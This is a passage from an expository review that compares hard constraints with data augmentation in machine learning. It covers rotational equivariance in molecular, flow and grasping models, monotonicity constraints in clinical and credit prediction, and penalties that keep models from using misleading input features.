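| 8 | 1,600 | 200 | 6,400 | never |
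| 12 | 6,400 | 400 | never | never |

At 12-fold symmetry, the invariant model needed 400 examples and the plain network needed 6,400, or 16 times as many. The simplest theoretical argument predicts a ratio equal to the number of rotations, which is 12 here. The training sets grew by doubling, so the measured ratio had to be a power of two and could match the prediction only roughly. Adly also trained a network with a penalty on large weights to check whether any restriction of similar strength would help. This network did no better than the plain one, and it never reached the target at 8-fold or 12-fold symmetry.

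A saving is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Across all values of n, each doubling of n multiplied the saving by about 2.4, which corresponds to a slope of 1.28 on logarithmic scales, where theory predicts 1. Treating the table's entries as exact gives a 95% interval of 0.92 to 2.05 for this slope. Adly then repeated the experiment with new seeds and a slightly different training procedure. The saving at n = 6 was again eightfold, but at n = 12 it fell to twofold (1,600 examples against 3,200). A stricter bootstrap on these new runs, which also allows for variation between seeds, gave an interval of −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero. The work is an exploratory preprint by a single independent researcher, who discloses choosing the slope as the main measure after seeing the data.

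### Why training on the average was not enough

The last column of the table, where augmentation appears to do far worse, comes from an unusual training procedure. For each input, the network processed all n rotated copies, and the loss depended only on the average of the n outputs. Ordinary augmentation computes a separate loss for every copy, which penalises variance between the outputs, but a loss on the average does not. If the target is 1 and there are two copies, outputs of 5 and −3 fit as perfectly as outputs of 1 and 1.

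This training does not require the network to answer correctly on any single copy, so its failure when Adly tested it on single copies is unsurprising. In the repeat experiment, it failed from n = 4 on and needed 3,200 examples at n = 3, compared with 50 for the invariant model. When Adly also averaged over rotations at test time, its accuracy matched the invariant model's to the last digit at every epoch of all 245 comparable runs. The match was guaranteed because a network that averages in both training and testing is the invariant model. A developer who trains a network on its averaged output therefore has to average in deployment too. Adly did not test ordinary augmentation, so the table is not evidence against it. The match also depends on averaging at the output. If a network shares weights across orientations in every layer, the constraint also shapes its internal features, and averaging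 an ordinary network's outputs would not reproduce that.

### A constraint with the wrong symmetry

In the column for wrong rotations, the network averaged over the same number of copies and used the same amount of compute, but Adly spaced the rotations at 0.7 times the correct angle, so at n = 12 they were 21° apart instead of 30°. This network needed more data than the plain one at every n from 3 up, and at n = 12 it never reached the target.

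A short calculation shows why. Averaging over twelve rotations 21° apart shrinks a pattern with twelve lobes to about a tenth of its strength, because the rotated lobes mostly cancel. To produce the right output, the network underneath has to exaggerate the pattern about tenfold. (Twelve steps of 21° also stop short of a full circle, so this average isn't exactly invariant to anything. It is a misplaced average more than a false symmetry.)

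The statistical evidence is clearest for the comparison between the wrong and the right rotations. The slopes differ by 1.97, with an interval of 0.79 to 3.26. Adly cites this interval to support the stronger claim that a wrong constraint is worse than none, but this comparison doesn't test that claim. The slope for wrong rotations against no remedy is −0.77, which is consistent with the claim, but its interval, −1.93 to 1.48, includes zero.

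Mistakes of this kind are easy to make in chemistry. Rotating an isolated molecule changes none of its properties, but reflecting it can, because a molecule and its mirror image can act differently in the body. For this reason, *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (Nowara, Rackers and colleagues, 2025) leaves reflections out of the symmetries it considers.

### Molecules, flows and grasps

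Few studies compare a constraint with ordinary augmentation in otherwise identical networks. The method of Gerhartz and colleagues makes this easy. Their constrained network gives each atom axes computed from its surroundings. Giving every atom the same randomly chosen axes instead has the same effect as rotating the whole molecule at random, so the constrained and augmented networks have the same architecture and training settings. Gerhartz and colleagues trained both on growing fractions of QM9, a standard collection of small organic molecules with computed properties, and measured their errors in predicting the size of the dipole moment and the energy of one electron orbital.

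The constrained network's error fell faster on both properties as the training data increased, but the augmented network was sometimes more accurate when data were scarce. In linear regression, by contrast, invariance helps most when data are scarce. One possible reason for the difference is that the constrained network also had to learn how to choose its local axes, and poorly chosen axes could increase the error more than the symmetry reduces it. Gerhartz and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they report that their group had seen the same pattern with a different network and dataset.

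The turbulence study of McConkey and colleagues compares a constrained network, a network trained on augmented data, and a network with neither remedy. Each network reconstructs a detailed flow from a version with a quarter of the resolution in each direction. The networks trained on 1,500 snapshots each from a simulation of fluid moving between two walls, taken either from the middle of the channel or from near a wall. The tests used later moments of the same flow, a faster and more turbulent flow, and the region the network had not trained on. In all six combinations of training region and test, the constrained network had the lowest error or tied for it. But its lead over the augmented network was never more than about 6%, and for the faster flow it was at most 2%. The largest improvement over no remedy was about 16%.

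These margins are small partly because turbulent eddies appear in many orientations, so ordinary snapshots already contain rotated examples of similar structures. McConkey and colleagues measured how far each network's output departed from exact equivariance and found that the departure shrank as the training set grew, even without augmentation. It shrank faster in the middle of the channel, where the flow has less of a preferred direction than near the walls. Augmentation reduced it further, most of all near the walls. In this case, the networks did learn the desired behaviour from more of the same data, because the source already contained many counterexamples.

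The constraint has a clearer advantage in robotic grasping. In *Equivariant Volumetric Grasping*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find good grips on tabletop objects from a single camera's depth image. Imposing equivariance to quarter turns about the vertical axis raised the share of successful grasps in simulation from 90.9% to 93.7%. The comparison network had the same layout, computation and speed, but used neither remedy and had four times as many weights. Two earlier versions of the design also improved by about three points.

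Song and colleagues also trained augmented networks on different fractions of the data. The constrained network did best overall, although an augmented one cleared slightly more objects at one data size. For a second, more complex grasp planner, augmentation generally gave worse results than no remedy. The quarter turns were valid, so incorrect labels were not the cause. Song and colleagues suggest that augmentation hurt because the network had to learn four versions of the same skill with a fixed number of weights and a fixed amount of training. If so, a larger network or longer training might remove the harm, but they did not try either.

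The only comparison here for molecule generation can't separate the effect of the remedy from the effect of network size. Nowara and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network with 111 million weights on randomly rotated molecules. Their equivariant network had only half a million weights, because larger equivariant networks took too long to train. Both networks generate variants of a given molecule. Of the large network's molecules, 72% were chemically stable and 57% were distinct, compared with 41% and 95% for the small network.

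The experiments within the ordinary design are more informative. Rotating the starting molecule lowered the share of stable molecules only from 72% to 71% for the large augmented network, but from 66% to 61% without augmentation. The share also fell by three to five percentage points for augmented networks that were smaller or had half the training data. For the simpler task of removing noise from a molecule, even networks trained on 1% of the data gave nearly the same result in every orientation. The amount of data and capacity that augmentation needs therefore depends on the task, and a network that handles rotations well in a single step can still give results that depend on orientation when it applies that step repeatedly.

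### Consistency and accuracy

A symmetry requires a model to give matching answers for rotated inputs, but the answers can match and still be wrong. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, states this precisely for models that predict how a scene will change after an action. Let F be an equivariant model and let g be a rotation that also applies to the true outcome y. The error on the rotated example is

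‖F(gx) − gy‖ = ‖gF(x) − gy‖ = ‖F(x) − y‖.

The first step uses equivariance, and the second uses the fact that rotations preserve lengths. The error is therefore the same in every orientation, for any weights, even if the training data covers only a narrow range of orientations.

Wang trained models on a limited range of orientations and measured the ratio of their error outside that range to their error inside it. The ratio was 1.00 for equivariant models. For ordinary networks without augmentation, the median ratio was 12.7 in a two-dimensional task and 17.2 in a three-dimensional one. Augmentation with the full set of rotations reduced the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46. But in three dimensions the equivariant model's error was 0.43 at every orientation, where 1 is the error from predicting that nothing changes. The ordinary networks, which were several times larger, fitted the training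 orientations at least as well. These are small experiments by a single author, but there is also a proof that an equivariant model's error is the same at every orientation.

Nowara and colleagues found a case where accuracy and consistency favour different networks. They trained networks to predict how far a molecule's shape departs from a sphere, a quantity that rotation cannot change. Among networks that also learned to remove noise from their inputs, the one without augmentation was closer to the true values, with an average error of 0.035 against 0.046. But its predictions for rotated versions of the same molecule differed from one another by 0.130 on average, compared with 0.019 for the augmented network. A developer who looked only at the error against the true values would have picked the inconsistent network. (Among networks trained on the shape task alone, the augmented one was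 better on both counts.)

Augmentation can also teach a network a symmetry for one output but not another. Song and colleagues rotated their test scenes and compared each prediction with the prediction for the original scene, rotated to match. The augmented network had learned fairly well that the quality of a grasp at a given spot stays the same under quarter turns. Its predictions of the gripper's angle, which must turn with the scene, did not improve comparably at those turns. The constrained network's predictions matched to within rounding error for both outputs. An output that must change in a particular way seems harder to learn from rotated examples than one that must stay fixed.

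### Does scale make the constraint unnecessary?

As data and computing power grow, a large enough network might learn a symmetry without having it built in. Brehmer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, using transformers, a general-purpose type of network, on simulated interactions between rigid bodies. With a limited dataset, the equivariant networks were more accurate, but networks trained with augmentation could catch up given enough passes through the data. When the researchers fixed the amount of computation instead, the equivariant networks did better at every amount tested. Augmentation can make up for missing data, but learning each pattern in many orientations takes computation that the constrained network can use for other things.

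The constraint compares better when compute is measured in arithmetic operations than when it is measured in time, because some equivariant networks use operations that run slowly on ordinary hardware. Nowara and colleagues' equivariant network took 90 minutes for one pass through its training data, while the ordinary network, with 200 times as many weights, took two hours. Gerhartz and colleagues' method, which also builds in the symmetry, trained four to five times faster than Equiformer, a widely used equivariant network that relies on these slow operations. However, the faster method's errors on orbital energies were about 35 to 50% higher.

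Enforcing symmetry under a small set of rotations takes much less computation. The constrained flow network of McConkey and colleagues trained in about the same time as the ordinary one. The main grasping network of Song and colleagues took 25 milliseconds per scene, the same as its unconstrained counterpart. An earlier planner that handles all rotations in space took about three seconds, though on a different graphics card. Song and colleagues chose quarter turns about the vertical axis partly to limit computation. Gravity leaves most objects standing or lying on the table, so these rotations cover much of the useful variation.

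AlphaFold 3, the protein-structure model that Abramson and colleagues described in 2024, is the best-known example of a system that dropped the constraint. AlphaFold 2 produced its structures with a component designed to be equivariant to rotations. AlphaFold 3 instead generates atom positions directly with a more ordinary network, trained on randomly rotated and shifted structures. Its success shows that a leading model doesn't need built-in equivariance. But AlphaFold 3 also changed the method of generation, the training data and the range of molecules covered, so its success doesn't show that removing the constraint improved accuracy. Exact equivariance also matters less for this task, because a biologist who wants the shape of a protein doesn't care which way the predicted structure faces.

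Small errors matter more in simulation because they can accumulate over a very large number of tiny time steps. Researchers run such simulations with an interatomic potential, a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Suppose the predicted energy E changes slightly with a molecule's angle φ. If the forces are derived from that energy, the model applies a torque of −dE/dφ, and an isolated molecule at rest starts to spin.

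In *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024) simulated water with an unconstrained network that had learned approximate invariance from its training. In bulk water, the remaining asymmetry had negligible consequences. In the gas phase, where the model had to extrapolate, they could detect artefacts, but the simulations stayed stable. Rhodes and colleagues (2025) also report, in *Orb-v3*, that potentials without built-in rotational symmetry can predict physical properties accurately, and that their family of models saves a lot of time and memory. Those models differ in several design choices, so the savings can't be attributed to dropping equivariance alone.

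The most serious physical failures of unconstrained potentials come from dropping a different constraint, energy conservation. In a conservative model, the forces are the derivatives of a single energy function, so moving the atoms around a closed loop can't create energy. Some fast models predict the forces directly and lose this guarantee. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2025) shows that such models can make simulations unstable and can prevent a search for a molecule's resting shape from settling properly. It describes rotational symmetry as the easier case, because energy conservation is harder to learn from data, monitor and correct. A developer can check a potential's rotational symmetry at any time by rotating an input, and can reduce the error by averaging over a few orientations. For potentials, then, the evidence for a hard constraint is stronger for energy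 conservation than for rotational symmetry.

### When the symmetry is only approximate

Many useful symmetries are only approximate. A molecule near a charged surface has a slightly different energy in each orientation, but an invariant model can at best predict the average over orientations. Its mean squared error cannot fall below the variance of the true energy across orientations, however much data it has.

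A slightly false constraint can still improve accuracy when data are scarce. In the earlier linear regression with ten features, assuming that the sign of one feature makes no difference forces that feature's weight to zero. If the true weight is 0.1 and all variances are 1, the false assumption adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the test error. Estimating the weight from n training examples instead adds 1/(n − 11) on average. The constrained model is therefore more accurate on average when n is below 111 and less accurate when n is above 111.

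Generated examples can contain the same mistake. If the developer adds a copy of each training input with the sign of that feature reversed and the label unchanged, least squares on the enlarged dataset also sets the feature's weight to zero. Augmentation is safer than a hard constraint only if it applies less than the full symmetry, such as small rotations, or if someone measures the labels of the rotated inputs instead of assuming they stay the same. Measured labels can reveal that the symmetry fails, which a hard constraint would hide.

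It also matters what has the symmetry. McConkey and colleagues point out that the equations governing the flow in their channel have rotational symmetry, but the flow itself doesn't, because the walls and the direction of flow are fixed. They argue that a network relating one flow quantity to another should respect the symmetry of the equations. This isn't quite certain for reconstruction from coarse data, because many detailed flows match the same coarse picture, and the most likely one near a wall may depend on where the wall is. In their experiment, however, the constrained network had the lowest error, even on held-out data from near the wall.

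The grasping networks did run into this kind of problem. Besides choosing grasps, they had to predict which parts of the workspace were occupied, including parts the camera could not see, and the constrained network was worse at this than the ordinary ones. Song and colleagues suggest that viewing the scene from one side breaks the symmetry. The objects could face any direction, but the hidden region is always on the far side from the camera, so the camera's position is useful information that an equivariant network may be unable to use. This did not noticeably affect grasping, for which predicting occupancy was only a supporting task.

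There is little evidence on how quickly the constraint's benefit fades as the symmetry weakens. Adly replaced up to 30% of the training labels with labels from a pattern without the symmetry and found that the constraint kept nearly all of its advantage. But the correct labels in the test remained perfectly symmetric, so this measures resistance to bad labels rather than to a false assumption of symmetry. Wang weakened the symmetry of the simulated world. The equivariant model's error in unfamiliar orientations rose, but it stayed below that of an ordinary network without augmentation even when more than half of the symmetry was gone.

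## Which works better when experts know the direction of an effect?

Doctors expect a more advanced cancer to lower a patient's chance of survival, and lenders expect late payments to raise the risk of default. These expectations give the direction of an effect but not its size. A model is consistent with them if its output is monotonic in the feature, meaning that the output never moves in the wrong direction when the feature increases and the other features stay fixed.

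Knowing the direction of an effect is weaker than knowing a symmetry, which gives the correct label for every transformed copy. If a developer raises the cancer stage in a patient's record, the chance of survival should not go up, but nobody knows exactly what it should be. The developer can impose that inequality directly as a constraint, whereas augmentation needs a label for the changed record.

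In experiments, hard constraints have guaranteed the right direction with little or no loss of accuracy, especially in models built from decision trees. Added examples have reduced violations but not eliminated them, although they also improved accuracy in some small neural networks. Few studies compare the two methods directly.

### Building the direction into the model

Boosted trees are a common choice for tables of patient or customer records. The model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which splits the training examples into groups and assigns a value to each group. To impose an increasing effect, the training algorithm rejects any split on the constrained feature that would give the higher side a lower value. It must also stop later splits from undoing this order. If the two sides have the values 0.2 and 0.4, XGBoost, a popular implementation, keeps every later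 group on the low side at or below the midpoint, 0.3, and every later group on the high side at or above it. Each tree is then monotonic, so their sum is too.

A neural network's output can't fall when an input rises if the developer requires non-negative weights on every path from that input to the output and uses increasing activation functions. But as *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) points out, the usual activation functions are convex, and a network that combines them with non-negative weights can only produce convex functions. Suppose the risk is 0 at dose 0 and 1 at doses 1 and 2. A convex function is never higher at a midpoint than the average of the two ends, so a network that is right at doses 0 and 2 can predict at most 0.5 at dose 1. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2023) solves this by mixing activation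 functions of different shapes. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) adds that non-negative weights can also interfere with the standard methods for choosing starting weights.

A lattice model stores a table of output values at grid points and interpolates between them. Training keeps each value at least as high as the value one step lower along the constrained feature, and interpolation preserves that order between grid points.

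All three methods guarantee monotonicity for every input, but they allow the output to stay flat. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, simulated credit-style risk scores based on a customer's history of exposure. When exposures rose beyond the range of the training data, the scores from constrained trees levelled off. The trees still satisfied the constraint, but their scores no longer ranked riskier customers above less risky ones.

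### Penalties at sampled points

A soft constraint penalises movements in the wrong direction. For an increasing effect, the loss might be

L(f) = E(f) + λ · average of max(0, f(x) − f(x⁺)),

where E(f) is the ordinary training error and x⁺ is a copy of x with the feature raised a little. *DIM* (2025) uses a penalty of this general kind to predict how many trips people make in different parts of a city, for which more jobs in an area should never mean fewer trips. The method works with standard networks and needs no change to their architecture.

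In one experiment in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), a penalty for violating the constraint on a fixed grid of points fell to zero, but the function still went the wrong way between those points. Across the paper's tests on monotonic and convex functions, the penalty method produced a function without violations in only 2 of 100 runs. The augmented Lagrangian, a more elaborate soft method, succeeded in 73, and the paper's own method succeeded in all of them. However, the paper's method began to produce violations in a convexity test with more input features, because the same number of points covers a larger space more thinly. A network with convexity built in had no violations in that test, though it fitted the data less closely.

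Tan likewise found violations of monotonicity in models trained with a penalty, but none in models that were monotonic by construction. The guarantee held even when random parts of the network were switched off, a common way to estimate a prediction's uncertainty.

### Survival after prostate cancer

Vallon and colleagues tested hard constraints using the records of 85,432 US patients who had surgery or radiation for prostate cancer diagnosed in 2004 or 2005. Their models used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of patients were.

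To decide which directions to impose, they asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival if the others stayed fixed. They kept the features for which a majority expected a consistent direction, and discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. This left nine features that should each lower survival as they increase: age, other illnesses, four measures of how far the cancer had spread, the blood level of a protein called PSA, and two grades that describe the cancer cells.

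Vallon and colleagues then trained boosted trees with and without the nine constraints. They used 18 training set sizes from 100 to 8,000 patients, drew 300 random samples at each size, and tested every model on the same 17,087 other patients. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, which is 0.5 for guessing. The constraints improved AUC at sizes of 100 and 200. From 300 patients upwards, they neither raised nor lowered it noticeably, in line with D'Amour and colleagues' conjecture.

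More data did not make the unconstrained model monotonic. With 68,345 training patients, both models had an AUC of 0.77, but the unconstrained model's predicted survival still rose at some points as the tumour stage, PSA level or secondary cell grade got worse. These reversals occurred at both common and rare values. Vallon and colleagues found them by setting a feature to each of its values in turn for all test patients and averaging the predictions at each value. Averaging can hide reversals that affect only some patients, so there may have been more.

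They also reversed all nine constraints, forcing predicted survival to rise with age, stage and the other constrained features. This model did worse than the unconstrained one at every training set size. The data therefore left the model some freedom, but not enough to fit an arbitrary set of directions. They also broadly supported the clinicians' directions.

The study shows that the constraints did little harm to performance, but it did not test whether adding training examples would have worked as well.

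In a separate experiment, six clinicians compared constrained and unconstrained models on 216 patients, 36 each. For each patient, they saw a bar chart for each model showing the five features that most influenced its prediction, without knowing how the models differed. They preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is consistent with choosing at random. They chose it more often when the two models' explanations differed more. Each additional unit on the study's scale of difference multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.34 (p = 0.031).

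Vallon and colleagues see this as early evidence that clinicians' preferences could one day guide the training of such models. The evidence is thin because only one clinician judged each patient and all the models were trained on just 400 patients. Because the overall rate was slightly below half, the trend also implies that clinicians leaned towards the unconstrained model when the two were similar. The charts may be part of the difficulty, since they explain one prediction at a time, while a violation concerns how the prediction would change if the patient had, say, a more advanced tumour.

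### Making up the labels

Augmentation requires the developer to label the added examples. *Enhancing Interpretability and Effectiveness in Recommendation with Numerical Features* (2025) derives these labels from the known direction. If a user clicked on an item, the developer adds a copy with the feature raised and labels it as a click. If the user did not click, the developer adds a copy with the feature lowered and labels it as a non-click.

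Adding copies of examples with the feature value changed can exaggerate the effect when outcomes are partly random. Suppose the feature makes no difference, and 50 of 100 users click at its low value and 50 of another 100 click at its high value. The developer copies the 50 clicks from low to high and the 50 non-clicks from high to low. The high value now has 100 clicks in 150 examples, a rate of 67%, and the low value has 50 in 150, or 33%. A monotonic constraint would have left both rates at 50%.

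Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, add examples only where the model breaks the rule. After training a network, they use a solver, a program that searches for inputs satisfying a set of logical and numerical conditions. For each training example, it looks for the worst violations: the highest prediction at any lower value of the constrained features, and the lowest prediction at any higher value. They add these inputs to the training data, retrain the network and repeat. (They call each violation a counterexample, but it begins as a pair of inputs whose predictions are in the wrong order, with no correct label attached.)

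The labels for the added inputs come from a rule of thumb. In classification, the added inputs get the label of the original example. In regression, the original and the added inputs all get the average of the model's predictions for them. If a model values a three-room house at 200, but would value it at 230 with two rooms and 170 with four, all three versions get the label 200. Training on these labels removes the reversed trend by teaching the model that the number of rooms makes no difference for this house, although the true price presumably rises with more rooms.

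Sivaraman and colleagues tested the method on four small public datasets, where it reduced violations on test data by 62% on average. The reductions ranged from 100% for the effect of working hours on income to about 25% (from 8 violations to about 6) for the effect of the number of rooms on house prices.

### Repairing predictions after training

Because violations remained, Sivaraman and colleagues added a step at prediction time. Let S be the set of features in which the output should increase. For an input x, the solver searches all inputs x′ that are no higher than x in any of these features and identical to it in the others. The system then returns the highest prediction it finds:

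f_up(x) = max { f(x′) : x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ for i in S, and x′ⱼ = xⱼ otherwise }.

The upper envelope of the network f uses the highest prediction at the same or lower input values. If the network predicts 100, 160, 150 and 140 for houses with one to four rooms, the upper envelope predicts 100, 160, 160 and 160. The lower envelope uses the lowest prediction at the same or higher values, which gives 100, 140, 140 and 140. The system uses whichever envelope fits the training data better.

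The upper envelope is monotonic for any network because raising a feature in S only adds inputs to the set that the solver searches, and the maximum of a larger set can't be lower. The lower envelope is also monotonic, because raising a feature removes inputs from the set and the minimum of a smaller set can't be lower.

The table gives average squared errors on test data for two of the datasets. The constraints apply to a car's weight and engine size in the first dataset and to the local crime rate in the second. Min-max networks and deep lattice networks guarantee monotonicity by restricting the model class.

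| Method | Monotonic everywhere? | Fuel economy | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No | 9.33 | 14.37 |
| Added violations | No | 8.86 | 11.66 |
| Envelope only | Yes | 9.63 | 14.02 |
| Added violations and envelope | Yes | 8.89 | 11.07 |
| Min-max network | Yes | 11.60 | 25.89 |
| Deep lattice network | Yes | 16.56 | 12.06 |

The added examples account for most of the improvement in accuracy, while the envelope provides the guarantee. The improvement over an ordinary network is uncertain because the data were split only three ways, and the errors typically varied by two or three points across those splits. On the two classification datasets, the combined method did about as well as the deep lattice network.

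The table does not show that augmentation works better than constraints, because the envelope is itself a hard constraint that the system applies after training. The two restricted networks also have different architectures from the ordinary one, and more flexible monotonic networks have appeared since. There was also a limit to how much the added examples could help. When Sivaraman and colleagues selected the version of the network with the fewest violations instead of the lowest training error, its envelope was less accurate than the original network's envelope.

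The envelope that provides the guarantee also slows prediction. It could add a few seconds to each prediction even for networks with three layers of 12 or 16 units, with longer delays for larger networks. A constrained boosted tree needs no extra step at prediction time.

### Directions that express a norm

A direction can also be a rule about how a model should treat people. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, consider two such rules: a model should not penalise people for good attributes, and it should favour the less fortunate when all else is equal.

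Ordinary models can violate the expected direction of an effect even when the training data seem plentiful. Wang and Gupta trained a neural network on data from 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from their college grades and admission test scores. Among students with a test score of 15, the network rated those with a grade average of 2.7 as more likely to pass than those with 3.5. A second model, constrained so that its prediction could not fall as grades or test scores rose, had a test accuracy of 94.97%. Without the constraints, that model's accuracy was 94.89%, the same as the network's.

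In a second experiment, Wang and Gupta predicted credit card defaults in Taiwan. An unconstrained model gave people who were five or six months behind on their bills a lower risk than people two or three months behind, because it fit a few noisy examples. When the model used two features, a constraint that prevented this left test accuracy almost unchanged. When it used 24 features, six constraints reduced test accuracy from 82.02% to 80.86%. Wang and Gupta attribute this drop to the randomness of the sample, since training accuracy hardly changed. But the drop amounts to about 70 of some 6,000 test cases, and if both models were tested on the same cases, chance is a doubtful explanation.

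If the direction is a norm, however, a loss of accuracy is not evidence against it. Suppose past employers discriminated against older applicants, and a model trained on their ratings learns to mark people down for long experience. The test data come from the same employers, so the model scores higher if it repeats the discrimination. Wang and Gupta warn that a constraint may lower test accuracy in such cases. To correct the model with added examples, the developer would need ratings from people who did not discriminate.

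The constraint also covers less than the norm might suggest, because it applies only when all other features stay fixed. A model can score every poorer school above an otherwise identical richer one and still give poorer schools lower scores on average, if the two groups differ in other ways. In an experiment with school funding proposals, constraints reduced the largest gap in selection rates that disadvantaged a higher poverty level from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points, with no change in AUC.

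### When treatment hides the risk

Medical records can contradict a correct direction for a different reason. In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the models learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent them home without the care that had protected them.

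Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the features. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway because they couldn't see what other patterns like the asthma effect a neural network had learned, even though they knew how to correct that one.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. They trained it on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), and experts could inspect every curve. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, as do chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. An expert can repair this kind of model by deleting or redrawing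 a curve.

Accuracy on recorded outcomes is the wrong way to judge such a repair, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care, 20% would die without it, and 10% of other patients die. A model that predicts 5% for asthmatics matches the test records. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs the 20% prediction, but that prediction would score worse. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer and needs repair only before someone uses it to choose treatments.

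A monotonic constraint would repair only part of the error. If the model cannot treat asthma as lowering risk, the best fit to these records is to predict the overall death rate, 9.5%, for everyone. This is safer than 5% but less than half of the relevant 20%. A closer estimate requires information that is not in the records. Ideally, the added examples would be asthmatics who did not receive intensive care, but as Caruana and colleagues point out, it is usually unethical to change patients' treatment to collect such data. They also mention relabelling the asthmatics in the existing data as if they had died, which would confuse receiving care with dying.

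Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested constraints in a similar situation in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*. They used data on 435 patients from a UK bladder cancer trial to predict whether the cancer would return. It returned in 45.1% of patients with the least advanced tumours but only 28.4% of those at the next stage, the opposite of what clinicians expect. This is probably because sicker patients received stronger treatment, although the data cannot fully separate the effects of stage and treatment.

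Abbas and colleagues trained boosted trees on 18 features, with and without a constraint that predicted risk could not fall as any of seven features increased. They then made one feature at a time slightly worse for each patient and checked whether the predicted risk fell. In the unconstrained model, it fell in 74.3% of cases for tumour stage and 19.7% for the number of tumours, even though the effect of the number of tumours in the data matched what clinicians expected. The tumour stage failure reflects a misleading pattern in the data, while the other looks more like ordinary underspecification or overfitting. Standard checks of accuracy and calibration did not reveal either failure.

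The constraints removed every violation, and the AUC was 0.723 compared with 0.718 without them, a difference well within chance. But the constrained model almost stopped using tumour stage, which typically ranked 17th of the 18 features in importance, and relied on the unconstrained features instead, so it did not learn that advanced tumours are more dangerous. This may be why these constraints did not lower the AUC although they contradicted the data, whereas the reversed constraints in the prostate cancer study did harm. The reversed constraints covered age and eight other clinical features at once, and the remaining features may not have been able to replace them. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an imposed direction is correct.

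Abbas and colleagues argue that a model with no stage effect is safer to deploy than one with a reversed effect, because the reversed pattern would not appear in a clinic that assigns treatments differently. This is plausible, but they had no data from such a clinic. Both models had an AUC of 0.721 when tested on hospitals that were left out of training but belonged to the same trial.

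## Can a model be barred from using a misleading feature?

The constraints in the bladder cancer study had a side effect, which was that the model almost stopped using tumour stage. Developers want this effect when a feature is misleading, meaning that it accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not determine it, like the colour of the shapes or the trees behind the birds. If the feature has its own column in a table, the developer can delete it, but a model can often infer it from the other features. In a photograph, the background has no separate column to delete. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give a model the whole input and still stop it from relying on one part.

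Methods for barring a model from using a misleading feature have worked well when the developer could mark the feature in the training inputs. Methods that instead try to detect the feature from differences between datasets have rarely done much better on benchmarks than carefully tuned ordinary training. Most methods of both kinds are soft constraints that apply only at the training inputs, and a model can often satisfy them while still using the feature.

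### Penalising sensitivity to marked pixels

The input gradient of a network is the rate at which its output changes as each part of the input changes. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise this gradient wherever a person has marked the input as irrelevant. Their loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is the prediction error, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of that class. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if someone has marked part d of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The third term penalizes large weights θ. Ross and colleagues penalized use of the marked parts instead of deleting them because the marks may be imprecise.

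One test of the method used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant brought test accuracy back to the level for ordinary digits. Another dataset joined measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours so that either set could predict the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made almost no difference to a network trained with the penalty.

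A third experiment used tiny images that followed two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network learned the corner rule with every random seed, so comparing seeds would not have revealed the ambiguity. Penalising the network for using the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. This required marking the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included marked images.

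Held-out accuracy does not help choose the strength λ₁, because the held-out images contain the same misleading squares. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. Missing this value by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ₁ left the network no more accurate than chance.

The penalty covers only small changes to the marked pixels. Suppose colour runs from 0 for blue to 1 for red, and every training image is at 0 or 1. A network's score could stay flat from 0 to 0.4, climb steeply until 0.6, and then stay flat again. The score's gradient with respect to colour is zero at every training image, so the penalty is zero even though the score depends entirely on colour.

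*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing whole inputs. The developer supplies pairs of inputs that differ only in the misleading attribute, and training penalises differences in how much each learned feature contributes to the two predictions. The step function above would incur a large penalty on a pair made of a blue and a red version of the same square. However, making such pairs takes most of the work that augmentation would require.

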